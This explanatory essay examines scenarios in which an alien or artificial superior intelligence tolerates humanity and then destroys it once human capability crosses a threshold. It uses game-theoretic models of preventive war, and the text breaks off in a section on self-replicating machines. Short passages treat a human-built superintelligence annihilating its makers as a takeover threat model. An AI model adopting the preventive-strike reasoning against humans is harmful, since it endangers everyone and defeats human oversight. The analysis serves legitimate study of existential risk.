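# Sudden human extinction when a more advanced intelligence comes to see humanity as a threat

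## The scenario and where it comes from

Several writers on human extinction have described a scenario in which a far more intelligent entity leaves humanity alone for a long time, then quickly destroys it because human capability has grown past some point. The entity might be an extraterrestrial civilisation, a machine that such a civilisation left near Earth, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that humans built. A *superior intelligence* here means any entity, alien or artificial, that is far more capable than humanity and decides whether to attack it. The *threat threshold* is the level of human capability above which the superior intelligence prefers attacking humanity to leaving it alone. Humans would have no way of knowing where the threshold lies and could cross it through ordinary research.

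Nobody has observed a more advanced intelligence outside Earth. The economist Naudé (2023) takes the danger seriously in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* but acknowledges that there is no evidence of any life beyond this planet. The scenario rests on arguments, some of them mathematical, and many of these arguments came from science fiction.

The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. He called sudden extinctions "bangs", whether accidental or deliberate, but did not list extinction by aliens among them. He thought an encounter any time soon very improbable, so he pictured hostile aliens meeting a humanity already spread so widely between galaxies that conquering it would take ages. In the threshold scenario, a sudden end is conceivable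 only because the attack comes while everyone still lives on or near one planet.

### A chain of five claims

For the scenario to come true, each of the following has to hold:

1. A superior intelligence exists and can observe humanity.
2. It tolerates humanity at first.
3. Some human capability changes its assessment.
4. It prefers destroying humanity to containing it.
5. It succeeds before humans can respond.

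The scenario leads to sudden extinction only if every step in it holds. If the superior intelligence could sabotage whichever technology worried it with little effort, humans would lose the technology but survive. If it attacked and failed to kill everyone, the survivors would know what threat they faced.

The probability of the scenario is the probability of the first claim, times that of the second given the first, and so on down the list. If each of these probabilities is 50 percent, the scenario has about a 3 percent chance; if each is 90 percent, it has about a 59 percent chance. Nobody can estimate the inputs, so this is only arithmetic, but it gives an idea of how sure one must be of every claim to predict the outcome with any confidence. The claims also depend on one another. For example, a probe already inside the Solar System could both watch and surprise humans more easily than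 a civilisation a thousand light years away could.

Even the first claim, which seems modest, runs into a physical limit. Wandel (2022), in *The Fermi Paradox revisited*, points out that evidence of a technological civilisation on Earth has not yet travelled much beyond a hundred light years. Signs of life have travelled much further. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, notes that Earth's oxygen has been a visible sign of a biosphere for at least hundreds of millions of years. A distant observer could therefore know that Earth has life without knowing that it has a technological civilisation.

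### Three candidates

The most familiar candidate is a distant extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), biological or artificial, that watches from its own star system and attacks across interstellar space. Physics does not rule out such an attack. Turchin repeats a published calculation that a 1,000-kilogram projectile moving at 99 percent of the speed of light would carry the energy of 130 gigatonnes of explosive, about twenty times that of the world's nuclear stockpile. There would be little warning, because light from the launch would reach Earth only slightly before the projectile.

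Turchin nevertheless finds such a neighbour implausible because of the timing required. Ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 1,000 years to reach Earth from a civilisation 100 light years away. That civilisation could therefore have starships and not yet have arrived only if it acquired them within the last 1,000 years. Since the ages of civilisations might easily differ by 5 billion years, the chance of this coincidence is one in 5 million.

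A dormant probe avoids that coincidence, since it could have arrived at any time and stayed. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that advanced civilisations might station automatic monitors near the worlds of developing species. *Looking for Lurkers* (Benford, 2019) recounts this "sentinel hypothesis", in which the device would keep quiet until the local species reached some technological level, such as large-scale radio or interplanetary flight, and then make contact. Bracewell imagined the probe starting a conversation, but if it were built to attack instead, it would be a superior intelligence that treats a species as a threat once it reaches that level.

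*Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) lists places to look for alien technology, including the asteroid belt, the Lagrange points (where a small object can hold its position relative to a planet) and bodies that share Earth's orbit. Nothing has been found so far. In 1974 the writer Duncan Lunan proposed that a Bracewell probe had caused some puzzling delayed radio echoes from the 1920s, but according to Benford, Earth's magnetic environment explains them better. In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) accept that people have discovered no alien technology, but add that working devices could still be watching unnoticed, or dead ones could be lying on some planetary surface.

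The remaining candidate is an AI that humans build. Bostrom listed among his "bangs" a badly programmed superintelligence whose enormous intellectual advantage would let it annihilate its makers. Distance and the question of whether it exists no longer matter, because it would be built in full view of the people it might attack. It would also start out weaker than humans and gain on them, whereas an alien would see humans gaining on it, so the two would have different reasons to attack.

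If humans unknowingly live in a computer simulation, its operators could also be the more advanced intelligence. Bostrom remarks that human actions might prompt them to switch the simulation off.

### Deaths of a different kind

A superior intelligence could kill all humans without seeing them as a threat, if they were raw material or an obstacle to it. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether humanity would have survived by staying weak. In the threshold scenario, it would have. But if an expanding alien AI converted all the matter in the Solar System into its own structures, a possibility that Turchin also discusses, a village of farmers would die along with a spacefaring civilisation. Weakness would not help in Bostrom's example either, where a superintelligence is given a mathematical problem and turns the Solar System into a calculating device to solve it.

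Naudé gives one argument for attack out of fear and another for colonisation in pursuit of resources. The two motives can overlap in practice. He quotes a suggestion that a civilisation might colonise its neighbourhood as a prudent form of self-defence, to deny the space to a future aggressor. It still helps to ask whether the colonisers would have come anyway, because if so, no human achievement prompted them to come.

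Accidents also fail the test, in their case because nobody decides to destroy humanity. Turchin considers self-replicating machines that outlived their makers and drift between the stars, and alien physics experiments that set off a wave of destruction moving at light speed. A high-energy experiment on Earth might, in principle, also end the world by crossing an unseen threshold. This resembles the threat threshold, but it would be set by physics rather than by an observer. Nuclear war and engineered viruses likewise need no superior intelligence.

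### The Fermi paradox

The alien versions owe much of their appeal to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that extraterrestrial intelligence is common and the absence of any sign of it. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, and Michael Hart developed the question into a detailed argument in 1975.

Part of the expectation comes from the number of stars. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion, and Naudé cites an estimate that 22 percent of the Sun-like ones may have an Earth-size planet at a distance where water stays liquid. Time matters at least as much. Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026) reports a calculation from a new textbook on the search for ETI that a wave of probes spreading from star to star at roughly the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, launched in the 1970s, would have reached every star in the galaxy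 within 2 billion years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so a civilization that started early has had ample time to get here.

Naudé counts more than seventy-five proposed explanations for the silence. Bostrom describes a "Great Filter", at least one extremely improbable step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space. If that step lies in the past, for instance at the origin of life, the sky is empty without anyone having wiped out other civilisations. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes a deliberately mundane explanation, in which a modest number of civilisations exist but their technology levels off and they lose interest in exploring. Turchin himself expects fewer than one civilisation per galaxy. The silence fits all of these explanations at least as well as it fits a hostile superior intelligence, so it leaves room for one without giving much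 reason to believe in it.

### Berserkers, deadly probes and the dark forest

The idea of a machine built to wipe out life appeared first in fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* traces the theme to 1948, when Theodore Sturgeon wrote of a spaceship left over from an ancient war with a programme to wipe out organic life. The name "berserker" dates from January 1963. *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), first published as "Fortress Ship", describes a lifeless machine not much smaller in cross section than New Jersey, which could reduce the surface of a planet to dust and steam in two days. Its long-dead builders had made it to destroy anything that lived and had made it unpredictable. The men who fight it suspect that the decay of atoms in a block of isotope determines its tactics.

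This first berserker attacks all life, whether or not it poses a threat. The plot depends on the humans' expectation that it will attack as soon as it is sure that a pilot is helpless, and so no threat. The machine makes him play a simplified game of checkers to test whether its "mind weapon" has disabled him. Later writers kept the idea of a machine that goes on killing after its makers have gone. The term *berserker probe* now means a self-replicating machine that finds and destroys other civilisations.

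The astronomer and novelist David Brin brought the idea into the scientific debate with his paper *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), which reviewed the factors that might explain the absence of aliens. It emphasised a principle of non-exclusiveness, which holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. This principle counts against any explanation in which every civilisation stays at home, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. The "deadly probes" hypothesis needs only a rare exception. If one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and sends out replicating machines that destroy others soon after they discover radio, the sky will be quiet even if life is common and star travel is practicable. Brin judged the hypothesis consistent with all the known facts, but a hypothesis in which no witnesses survive can easily meet that standard.

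Once the scenario includes radio, a human capability can trigger the attack, because transmissions reveal our position even if the transmitter is harmless. Humans have been transmitting for more than a century without any visible consequence, but this record is hard to interpret because we could only observe it if we had survived.

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) provided a rational motive for one civilisation to destroy another. Its argument begins with two axioms, that survival is a civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep growing while the matter in the universe stays constant. It then adds two premises, mutual suspicion and sudden technological growth. Neither of two civilisations can be certain that the other means well or trusts it, and they are too far apart to settle the matter by talking. A civilisation that is harmless today may also leap ahead in less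 time than a message takes to travel between them, so even a weak one may be a threat. Liu compares the universe to a dark forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter, moving silently and shooting whatever life he finds.

The second premise explains why a superior intelligence would worry about an inferior one. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives an extreme example. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to the Voyager probes. Travellers heading towards Earth so close to the speed of light that their clocks run ten thousand times slower would see all of that history pass in less than a year. A new rival could therefore appear very quickly from their point of view, which the paper considers a strong motive for hiding or sending out berserkers.

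Scholars disagree about whether Liu's conclusion follows. Naudé presents a simple game in which striking first is always an alien civilisation's best move. Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that the two axioms are not enough, because peace can hold if civilisations can verify intentions or enforce treaties, or if defence is much easier than attack. Adding suspicion and sudden growth to the axioms strongly supports staying silent but gives weaker support for shooting, which is safer only when strikes usually succeed. Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision and finds that ten assume a known set of players. A real attacker could never be sure that no one else was watching. Dam shows that the case for striking first fails if there is a 50% chance that some unseen party will act, unless the attacker knows that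 every alternative would destroy it.

The dark forest also differs from Brin's galaxy in that humanity's neighbours are numerous and keeping quiet, rather than already killed by deadly probes. Liu's hunter shoots an infant as readily as a rival, so detection alone is fatal, and there is no period in which a civilisation is tolerated until it grows too capable.

### Turchin's unknown threshold

Turchin's 2018 classification makes that period of tolerance explicit. He sorts the dangers by three possible answers to the Fermi paradox: humanity is alone, others exist but remain unobserved, or they are already here. The berserkers belong to the last case. An alien AI whose expansion has already passed the Sun might choose to hide, perhaps to save its resources until conditions in the universe are better for computing. To protect itself, it would still have to prevent any adversary from developing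 inside its territory. Its machines could therefore be "waiting until humanity reaches some unknown threshold and only then attacking". Turchin adds that if humanity had already reached the threshold, nobody would be alive to discuss it.

In his second version, alien nanobots, machines the size of biological cells, could already be on Earth, too rare and too good at mimicry for scientists to notice. As instruments improved, scientists would eventually find them, and the discovery might lead to a confrontation.

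Turchin ranks three other risks as the largest: the absence of aliens (which would suggest that some catastrophe regularly stops civilisations like this one), a malicious message picked up by radio telescopes, and life inside an alien simulation. He reports that Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), in *Hunters in the dark*, considered deadly probes unlikely because humanity still exists and astronomers see no sign of probes at war with one another. Yet he warns in his conclusion that advancing technology could trigger sleeping berserkers. His passage on waiting probes suggests that one such technology could be self-improving AI, since machines guarding their territory would have to prevent humans from creating it.

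## How a gradual rise in capability can lead to a sudden attack

In Turchin's version of the scenario, human capability grows gradually but the attack is sudden. This could easily happen if a superior intelligence had to make a yes-or-no decision about attacking. It would compare the danger of leaving humanity alone with what it would lose by attacking, and a slow change in either could change its decision on a particular day.

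### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, suppose that the superior intelligence attacks if

*hL* > *C* + *rR*

Here *h* is the chance that humanity will seriously harm the intelligence if nobody intervenes, and *L* is the loss it would suffer. *C* is what it would lose by carrying out the attack, *r* is the chance that humans manage to retaliate, and *R* is the damage they would do. The left side is the expected loss from leaving humans alone, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking them. For simplicity, the attack is assumed to always succeed.

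Let *L* be 100, *C* be 1, *r* be 0.05 and *R* be 40. The expected loss from attacking is then 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3, so the superior intelligence attacks once *h* exceeds 3 percent. If *h* starts at 1 percent and rises by half a percentage point each decade, nothing happens for 40 years and then the attack comes. Humans would notice nothing special about the fortieth year, because their progress would look the same as in every earlier year.

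These numbers are invented, and changing them can move the threshold a long way. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.3 percent, which humans have already passed at the start. If the attack itself causes the attacker a loss of 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12 percent and the peace lasts 220 years. Two superior intelligences watching the same species could therefore reach opposite decisions.

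Growing capability may also make humans riskier to attack. Suppose that *r* starts at 5 percent and climbs by one percentage point a decade while *h* rises as before. Because *r* now grows almost as fast as *h*, the attack comes after 200 years instead of 40. If *r* climbs by 1.25 points a decade, *h* never catches up. This is *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses.

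The rule covers only the choice between attacking now and never attacking, but a superior intelligence could also make demands, offer a deal or attack later. Political scientists have studied the same options in wars between states, and their models help explain why a strong party might refuse to bargain with a weaker one that is catching up.

### Why a deal normally beats war

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, given that war is costly and risky. He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. This is the central result of the bargaining model of war.

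In the model, sides A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with chance *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict with AI and gives the example of even odds and 20 percent destruction. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the amount the war would destroy.

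A deal is still possible when one side is much stronger. If the stronger side, A, would beat B with probability 0.9, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, then war is worth 0.72 of the original total to A and 0.08 to B. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.72 and 0.92. B keeps little, but it survives. A superior intelligence therefore has no reason to fight just because it would win, since it could get most of what it wanted through a deal.

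This argument depends on war causing losses. Without them, the range of deals shrinks to a single point and the stronger side has no reason to prefer a deal. Goldstein restricts his analysis to opponents of roughly human-level power for this reason. He says such models don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. The bargaining model therefore fits a superior intelligence best if humans could do it some damage, or if it would lose something it values by destroying them.

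According to Fearon, essentially two mechanisms can lead rational states to war even though a deal exists. One is an *information failure*, in which the two sides' estimates of who would win differ too much for them to agree on a deal. If A thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 0.5, A will demand at least 0.72 of what is at stake and B will concede at most 0.6. The other is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it.

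Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal is not ruled out even when the prize seems impossible to share, such as control of a planet. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war would have given them and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway, so this too is a commitment problem.

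### How a power shift breaks the deal

A *power shift* is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. It can lead to a *preventive attack*, one made now because the target may become dangerous later. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes this from a *preemptive attack*, one made because the attacker believes that the target is about to strike. According to Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Humans in the threshold scenario are not about to strike anyone, so the attack on them would be preventive.

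Fear of a rising rival does not explain a war by itself. Fearon argued that "rational preventive war", like other familiar explanations, did not adequately show what would keep leaders from finding a less destructive bargain. The rising side has good reason to offer one, since it is weak now and would probably lose a war. A small example shows why its offer may not be enough to prevent an attack.

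Suppose two sides compete over two rounds, each with a pot of 1. A war in either round destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, and the winner of a first-round war takes both pots. The declining side has a 0.9 chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 0.2 chance in the second. If it fights in the first round, it can expect 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.44.

If the declining side keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pot in the first round, worth 1. In the second round, the rising side would win a war with chance 0.8, so war is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to it. The rising side will accept no less than that, which leaves at most 0.36 for the declining side. Even if the rising side gives up everything in the first round, peace is worth at most 1.36 to the declining side, which attacks because war is worth more.

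Both sides would have been better off with a different deal. If the rising side also handed over half of the second pot, the declining side would end up with 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the rising side would keep 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it can expect from a war now. But the declining side foresees that the rising side would break its promise in the second round, when it could get 0.64 by fighting.

A slower shift can make peace possible. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, war in the second round is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the rising side. The rising side can therefore credibly leave the other side up to 0.76 of the second pot. If the chance falls to 0.3, the declining side breaks even between attacking now and waiting.

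| Declining side's later chance of winning | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 1.76 | A deal is possible |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Break-even |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.36 | War |

Under Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown, the two sides fight if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is how much more the rising side can secure by fighting in the next round than by fighting now. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. In the example, the rising side's prospects from war improve from 0.16 to 0.64, a shift of 0.48, which exceeds the surplus of 2 − 1.44 − 0.16 = 0.40. With the slower shift, its prospects improve by only 0.08, well below the surplus.

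Two parties can often cooperate in repeated games because each can punish the other later for behaving badly. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this does not help when the loser of a war disappears, because nobody is left to punish the winner. In their version of the model, a war causes a fixed, one-time loss, and any lasting rise in one side's power rules out permanent peace if both sides care enough about the future, however they negotiate. A superior intelligence that expected to exist for millions of years might weigh the one-time loss from an attack in the same way.

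In the threshold scenario, humans cannot make the hidden observer an offer, as a state could with a rival, because they do not know it exists. The observer would have to reveal itself first, perhaps by ordering them to stop some line of research. It might choose not to because of the power shift. Humans could obey the order while they were weak and ignore it once they were strong, and by then they would also know that they had an enemy. If the observer could monitor them and enforce the order, it would no longer face this problem and would have much less reason to destroy them.

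### Gradual and abrupt shifts

Steady human progress might seem fairly safe if only large, rapid shifts in power cause war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) examines this idea with a model in which two states repeatedly bargain over territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. The territory a state holds in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next.

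As long as a small gain in territory brings only a small gain in military strength, the two states never fight. The state making demands takes territory in pieces, each just small enough that the other state would rather give it up than go to war. But suppose the border runs along a river, and controlling the far bank makes a successful invasion much easier. Then even the smallest concession across the river would cause a jump in the demanding state's power. The threatened state may prefer to fight at once, although both would be better off if the demanding state could promise not to exploit its new position.

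In this model, the concessions themselves shift the balance of power, whereas humans become stronger through their own research and growth. The weaker state also isn't necessarily safe just because there is peace. If extra territory greatly improves a state's chances of winning a war, the weaker state may lose its land piece by piece, without a war, until almost nothing is left.

In Powell's 1996 model, even a tiny jump can cause war between sufficiently patient states, because the one-time loss from fighting is negligible against an endless future. Powell later revised this conclusion. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction *d* of everything, the weaker side's chance of winning must jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war. The same formula applies when power shifts for outside reasons, such as economic growth. The threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of everything,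 but only about one point if it destroys 1 percent. A superior intelligence that could wipe out humans at almost no loss to itself might therefore attack in response to quite modest human progress.

Krainin (2015) finds that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. A long peace between a rising power and a declining one therefore does not rule out an eventual war caused by the shift.

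In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Iraq's programme had advanced step by step, but a finished weapon would have abruptly changed the balance of power between the two countries. Goldstein cites this case and repeats a list of other abrupt shifts that made war more likely, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. *Putin's Preventive War* also counts China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as preventive.

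The reactor strike resembles the threshold scenario in its timing but not in its scale, because Israel destroyed only a capability and not the whole country. Levy notes that even a limited power shift can trigger military action, which may be a limited strike. A superior intelligence could presumably choose its targets at least as carefully as an air force can, so the case is better evidence that it would sabotage a threatening capability than that it would exterminate humanity.

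Many power shifts pass without an attack. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argues that authoritarian leaders of declining powers have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has started one against a rising challenger. Democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. The claim covers only dominant powers in decline. Without that limit, Israel's attack in 1956 would seem to contradict it.

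*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that whether they led to war depended on the declining side's military strategy. War was likely if that side planned to win by manoeuvre, and the shift passed peacefully if it expected a war of attrition. In the decision rule, expecting a war of attrition raises *C*, but a superior intelligence that could kill everyone in an afternoon would have no reason to expect one.

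### Why a farsighted attacker would wait

This explains why a superior intelligence might attack, but makes it harder to see why it would wait. Humans were much easier to kill in 1600 than they are now, and could not have retaliated. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, make this point about extraterrestrials that see humanity as a danger to other civilisations. They think a strike would be particularly likely early in a civilisation's expansion, because the civilisation may become harder to destroy as it grows.

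The decision rule has the same problem. In the example, *h* rises from 1 to 3 percent on a regular schedule. If *h* is the chance that humans will *ever* do serious harm, a farsighted observer could not expect its own estimate to rise like this. If it knew that it would put the chance at 3 percent in 40 years, it should put it at 3 percent today. If *h* is only the chance of harm in the coming decade, the observer can add up the expected losses from each decade. The first three are 1, 1.5 and 2, which together exceed what it would lose by attacking, so it should attack now. A threshold makes sense only if something keeps the superior intelligence from acting on its forecast or gives it a reason not to.

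A more advanced civilisation may have only just found us. Baum and colleagues suggest that humanity's expansion may now be becoming detectable, because greenhouse gas emissions are changing the spectrum of light from Earth. Radio leakage would have made us detectable at around the same time. A civilisation 50 light years away would receive a broadcast 50 years after it left, and a weapon launched in response at almost the speed of light would take slightly more than another 50 years to arrive. The attackers would have to guess what humans could do a century after the broadcast, which would give them a reason to strike at the first sign of technology.

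Late detection is a good explanation for a sudden attack by a distant civilisation, but not for one by a probe that has been in the Solar System for a million years. It also means that the threshold for attack would be humans becoming visible, and they might have been just as unwelcome earlier if anyone had noticed them.

A superior intelligence that knew about humans all along might still have found it wasteful to attack every young species. Suppose it watches 1,000 of them, and five will eventually destroy 100 units of its resources each. Killing a young species takes 1 unit and carries no risk of retaliation, so killing all of them would use 1,000 units to prevent a loss of only 500. Now suppose that 50 species, including all five dangerous ones, later develop some warning sign. Even if each attack then takes 3 units, attacking these 50 uses 150 units and prevents the same loss. The superior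 intelligence therefore does better by waiting for the sign.

Watching and waiting makes sense only within certain limits. If self-replicating machines could kill a young species using 0.1 units of resources instead of 1, destroying all 1,000 would take just 100 units, and there would be no reason to wait. Watching also uses resources. In the example, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.35 units per species, because above that it would use more than it saves by preventing losses.

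Powell shows that a state may prefer to attack a rival if deterring it forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. He quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. He also worried that the United States might have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment, although it did not start one.

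Waiting also lets the superior intelligence learn whether humans are dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they will turn out to be, with *L* still at 100. Attacking today means a loss of 1, while never attacking means an expected loss of 10. But if the superior intelligence can wait until it knows, and then attack at a loss of 3 only if humans are dangerous, the expected loss is 0.3. Waiting is the best choice as long as the chance of disaster in the meantime stays below 0.7 percent. It also avoids an irreversible mistake in the nine cases out of ten where humans are harmless.

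Learning more about an adversary can lead to war. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. A superior intelligence could likewise watch humans for centuries and attack once their behaviour led it to the same conclusion about them.

Waiting for information is safe only if a warning comes before the danger. In Liu's dark forest, a weak civilisation is threatening because it may leap ahead before anyone can respond. If the superior intelligence believes this, it cannot safely wait for evidence. Goldstein quotes a similar observation about states, that a rapid shift in power leaves the declining side less time to gain allies or reach an accommodation and makes a military response more likely. The arguments for waiting and for acting early can both be right if human progress is harmless and predictable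 for a long time and only later approaches a stage where it could suddenly accelerate. The threat threshold would then lie shortly before that stage.

A superior intelligence that already knew everything might also delay for this reason. Suppose the two-round example had an earlier round, in which the declining side's chance of winning was also 0.9. If that side attacks immediately, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.16. If it waits one round and then attacks, it can expect 1.44 from the war plus its share of the first pot. The rising side would give it 0.92 of that pot in return for the delay, so waiting is worth 2.36. The best time to attack is the last round before the odds collapse. This fits Krainin's finding about delayed wars, but it requires that peace with humans be worth something to the superior intelligence. A hidden observer receives no concessions from humans, so it would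 need another reason to wait, for example because it valued humanity as an object of study or had better uses for its weapons in the meantime.

Moral restraint could have the same effect. Baum and colleagues describe extraterrestrials that value all civilisations. They would prefer humanity to survive, but might destroy it to protect others if they doubted that it would change its ways. Their reluctance can be counted as an additional loss from attacking. If destroying humans counts as a loss of 20, the total loss in the original example rises from 3 to 23, and the threshold rises from 3% to 23%. At an increase of half a percentage point per decade, humans would have 440 years instead of 40.

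Such a superior intelligence would wait for strong evidence that humanity is a threat, because killing a harmless species would be terrible. For the same reason, it would have reason to look for a less terrible response than extermination, such as giving a warning or destroying a few laboratories. Morality is therefore a better explanation for why it would tolerate humanity for so long than for why it would eventually attack.

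A machine following a fixed rule could attack even if none of these reasons applied at the time. Its builders might have told it to destroy any species that uses radio, or that sends a spacecraft beyond its own planet. The machine could do nothing for a million years and then attack on the day a species met the condition, without having to forecast anything. Brin's deadly probes, which act soon after a species discovers radio, could work like this.

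This leaves the question of why the builders didn't order the machine to kill everything it found. They may have thought that would take too many resources or be too cruel, or they may have wanted to spare species that would never leave their planet. They would also have had a reason to write the rule in advance, because a probe 1,000 light years from home would have to wait 2,000 years for an answer to any question. If its builders later changed their minds or died out, the probe might never receive word and would still be watching for the same sign.

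## Which human capabilities could be the trigger

The trigger could be a sign that a probe with a fixed rule watches for, or a reason for a superior intelligence that makes its own judgements to change them. In the decision rule above, a human capability moves the superior intelligence closer to attacking if it raises *h*, the chance that humans will do serious harm, or *L*, the loss they would cause. The superior intelligence also has to find out about the capability, and many of the technologies that worry writers on this subject would be very hard to see from another star.

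### Being detected and being dangerous

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a civilisation with today's human instruments could detect today's human technology.

| Human technology | Greatest distance in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Radio links to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
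| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so city lights would be invisible even from there. The radar and spacecraft signals have not yet had time to travel the maximum distances in the table. A more advanced observer would have better instruments but would still have to wait for the light to arrive.

How easily others can detect humans is a poor guide to how dangerous humans are. Planetary radar, by far the most visible capability, is a harmless tool that astronomers use to study asteroids and planets. A nuclear warhead in storage emits nothing that a distant telescope could pick up. A radio signal could still lead to an attack, as with Brin's deadly probes, but only because it reveals a species that may later build something more dangerous.

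### Fast interstellar probes

Any spacecraft fast enough to reach another star in a reasonable time is also a weapon. Turchin takes his figure for the energy of such a projectile from *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), a study of deterrence between civilisations. At a tenth of the speed of light, every 1,000 kilograms of spacecraft carries about 0.1 gigatonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. At half the speed of light the figure is 3.3 gigatonnes, and at 99 percent it is 131. Korhonen puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5 gigatonnes, which the same mass would match at about 64 percent of light speed.

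A fast probe would mainly endanger a civilisation that lives on one or a few worlds, because one spread over many stars could lose a planet and survive. Korhonen expects the most fearful neighbour to be a "single-system" civilisation, which can explore and industrialise the space around its star but cannot or will not settle anywhere else. Fast probes are therefore a more plausible trigger for a neighbour somewhat ahead of humanity than for one vastly ahead.

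The builders need not intend harm. Korhonen imagines a human probe flying past a supposedly uninhabited star and accidentally damaging a civilisation hiding there, which then strikes back to prevent further "attacks". He wants mission planners to rule this out beyond reasonable doubt, but admits that a civilisation that wanted to stay hidden would be difficult to find.

The potential victims would have little time to react. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might spot a probe like the one Project Daedalus proposed in the 1970s, approaching at 12 percent of light speed, only 12 to 24 hours before impact. They might notice its engine earlier, depending on the type. According to Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the visible light of an antimatter engine would be detectable from about 100 light years away if the observer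 is in line with the exhaust, but the X-rays of a fusion engine from only one light year. Radio emissions from a magnetic brake would be detectable from about 1,000 light years. These signs appear only while a ship is speeding up or slowing down, so a fusion-powered probe that never braked could cross between the stars almost unseen.

Humans have built nothing of this kind. A Voyager probe has a mass of about 800 kilograms and travels at roughly 17 kilometres per second, which gives it kinetic energy equivalent to less than 30 tonnes of TNT. It would be much more dangerous to a target that was itself moving fast.

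*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes travellers whose vessels move so close to the speed of light that they could see human history pass in under a year. At such speeds, anything drifting in a vessel's path hits it with enormous energy. At a time dilation factor of 10,000, a 2-kilogram object would strike with the energy of about 430 gigatonnes of TNT, and a 100-kilogram object with roughly the energy of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Humans can already put objects of that size in a vessel's path, since they have sent the Voyager probes into interstellar space. If such travellers exist, humans may have crossed their threshold for a threat in the 1970s, when the Voyagers were launched.

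All this is extremely speculative. The paper argues only that known physics permits such civilisations, and it accepts that an insurmountable technological obstacle may prevent them. Accelerating one vessel with the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid would take about 10²² watts, a billion times the power humanity now uses. Humans would also have to predict a vessel's route, because they would see it only a fraction of a second before it arrived. The travellers could make that harder by steering an unpredictable course.

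### Self-replicating machines

A fast probe might devastate a planet, but a machine that builds copies of itself from local materials could threaten every civilisation in the galaxy. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman estimated that one such machine, if it multiplied exponentially, could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years (*Cosmological thinking*, 2010). They concluded that no one sensible would build the machines because they were too much like viruses. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Sagan and Newman thought the machines would endanger their makers and any species they met.

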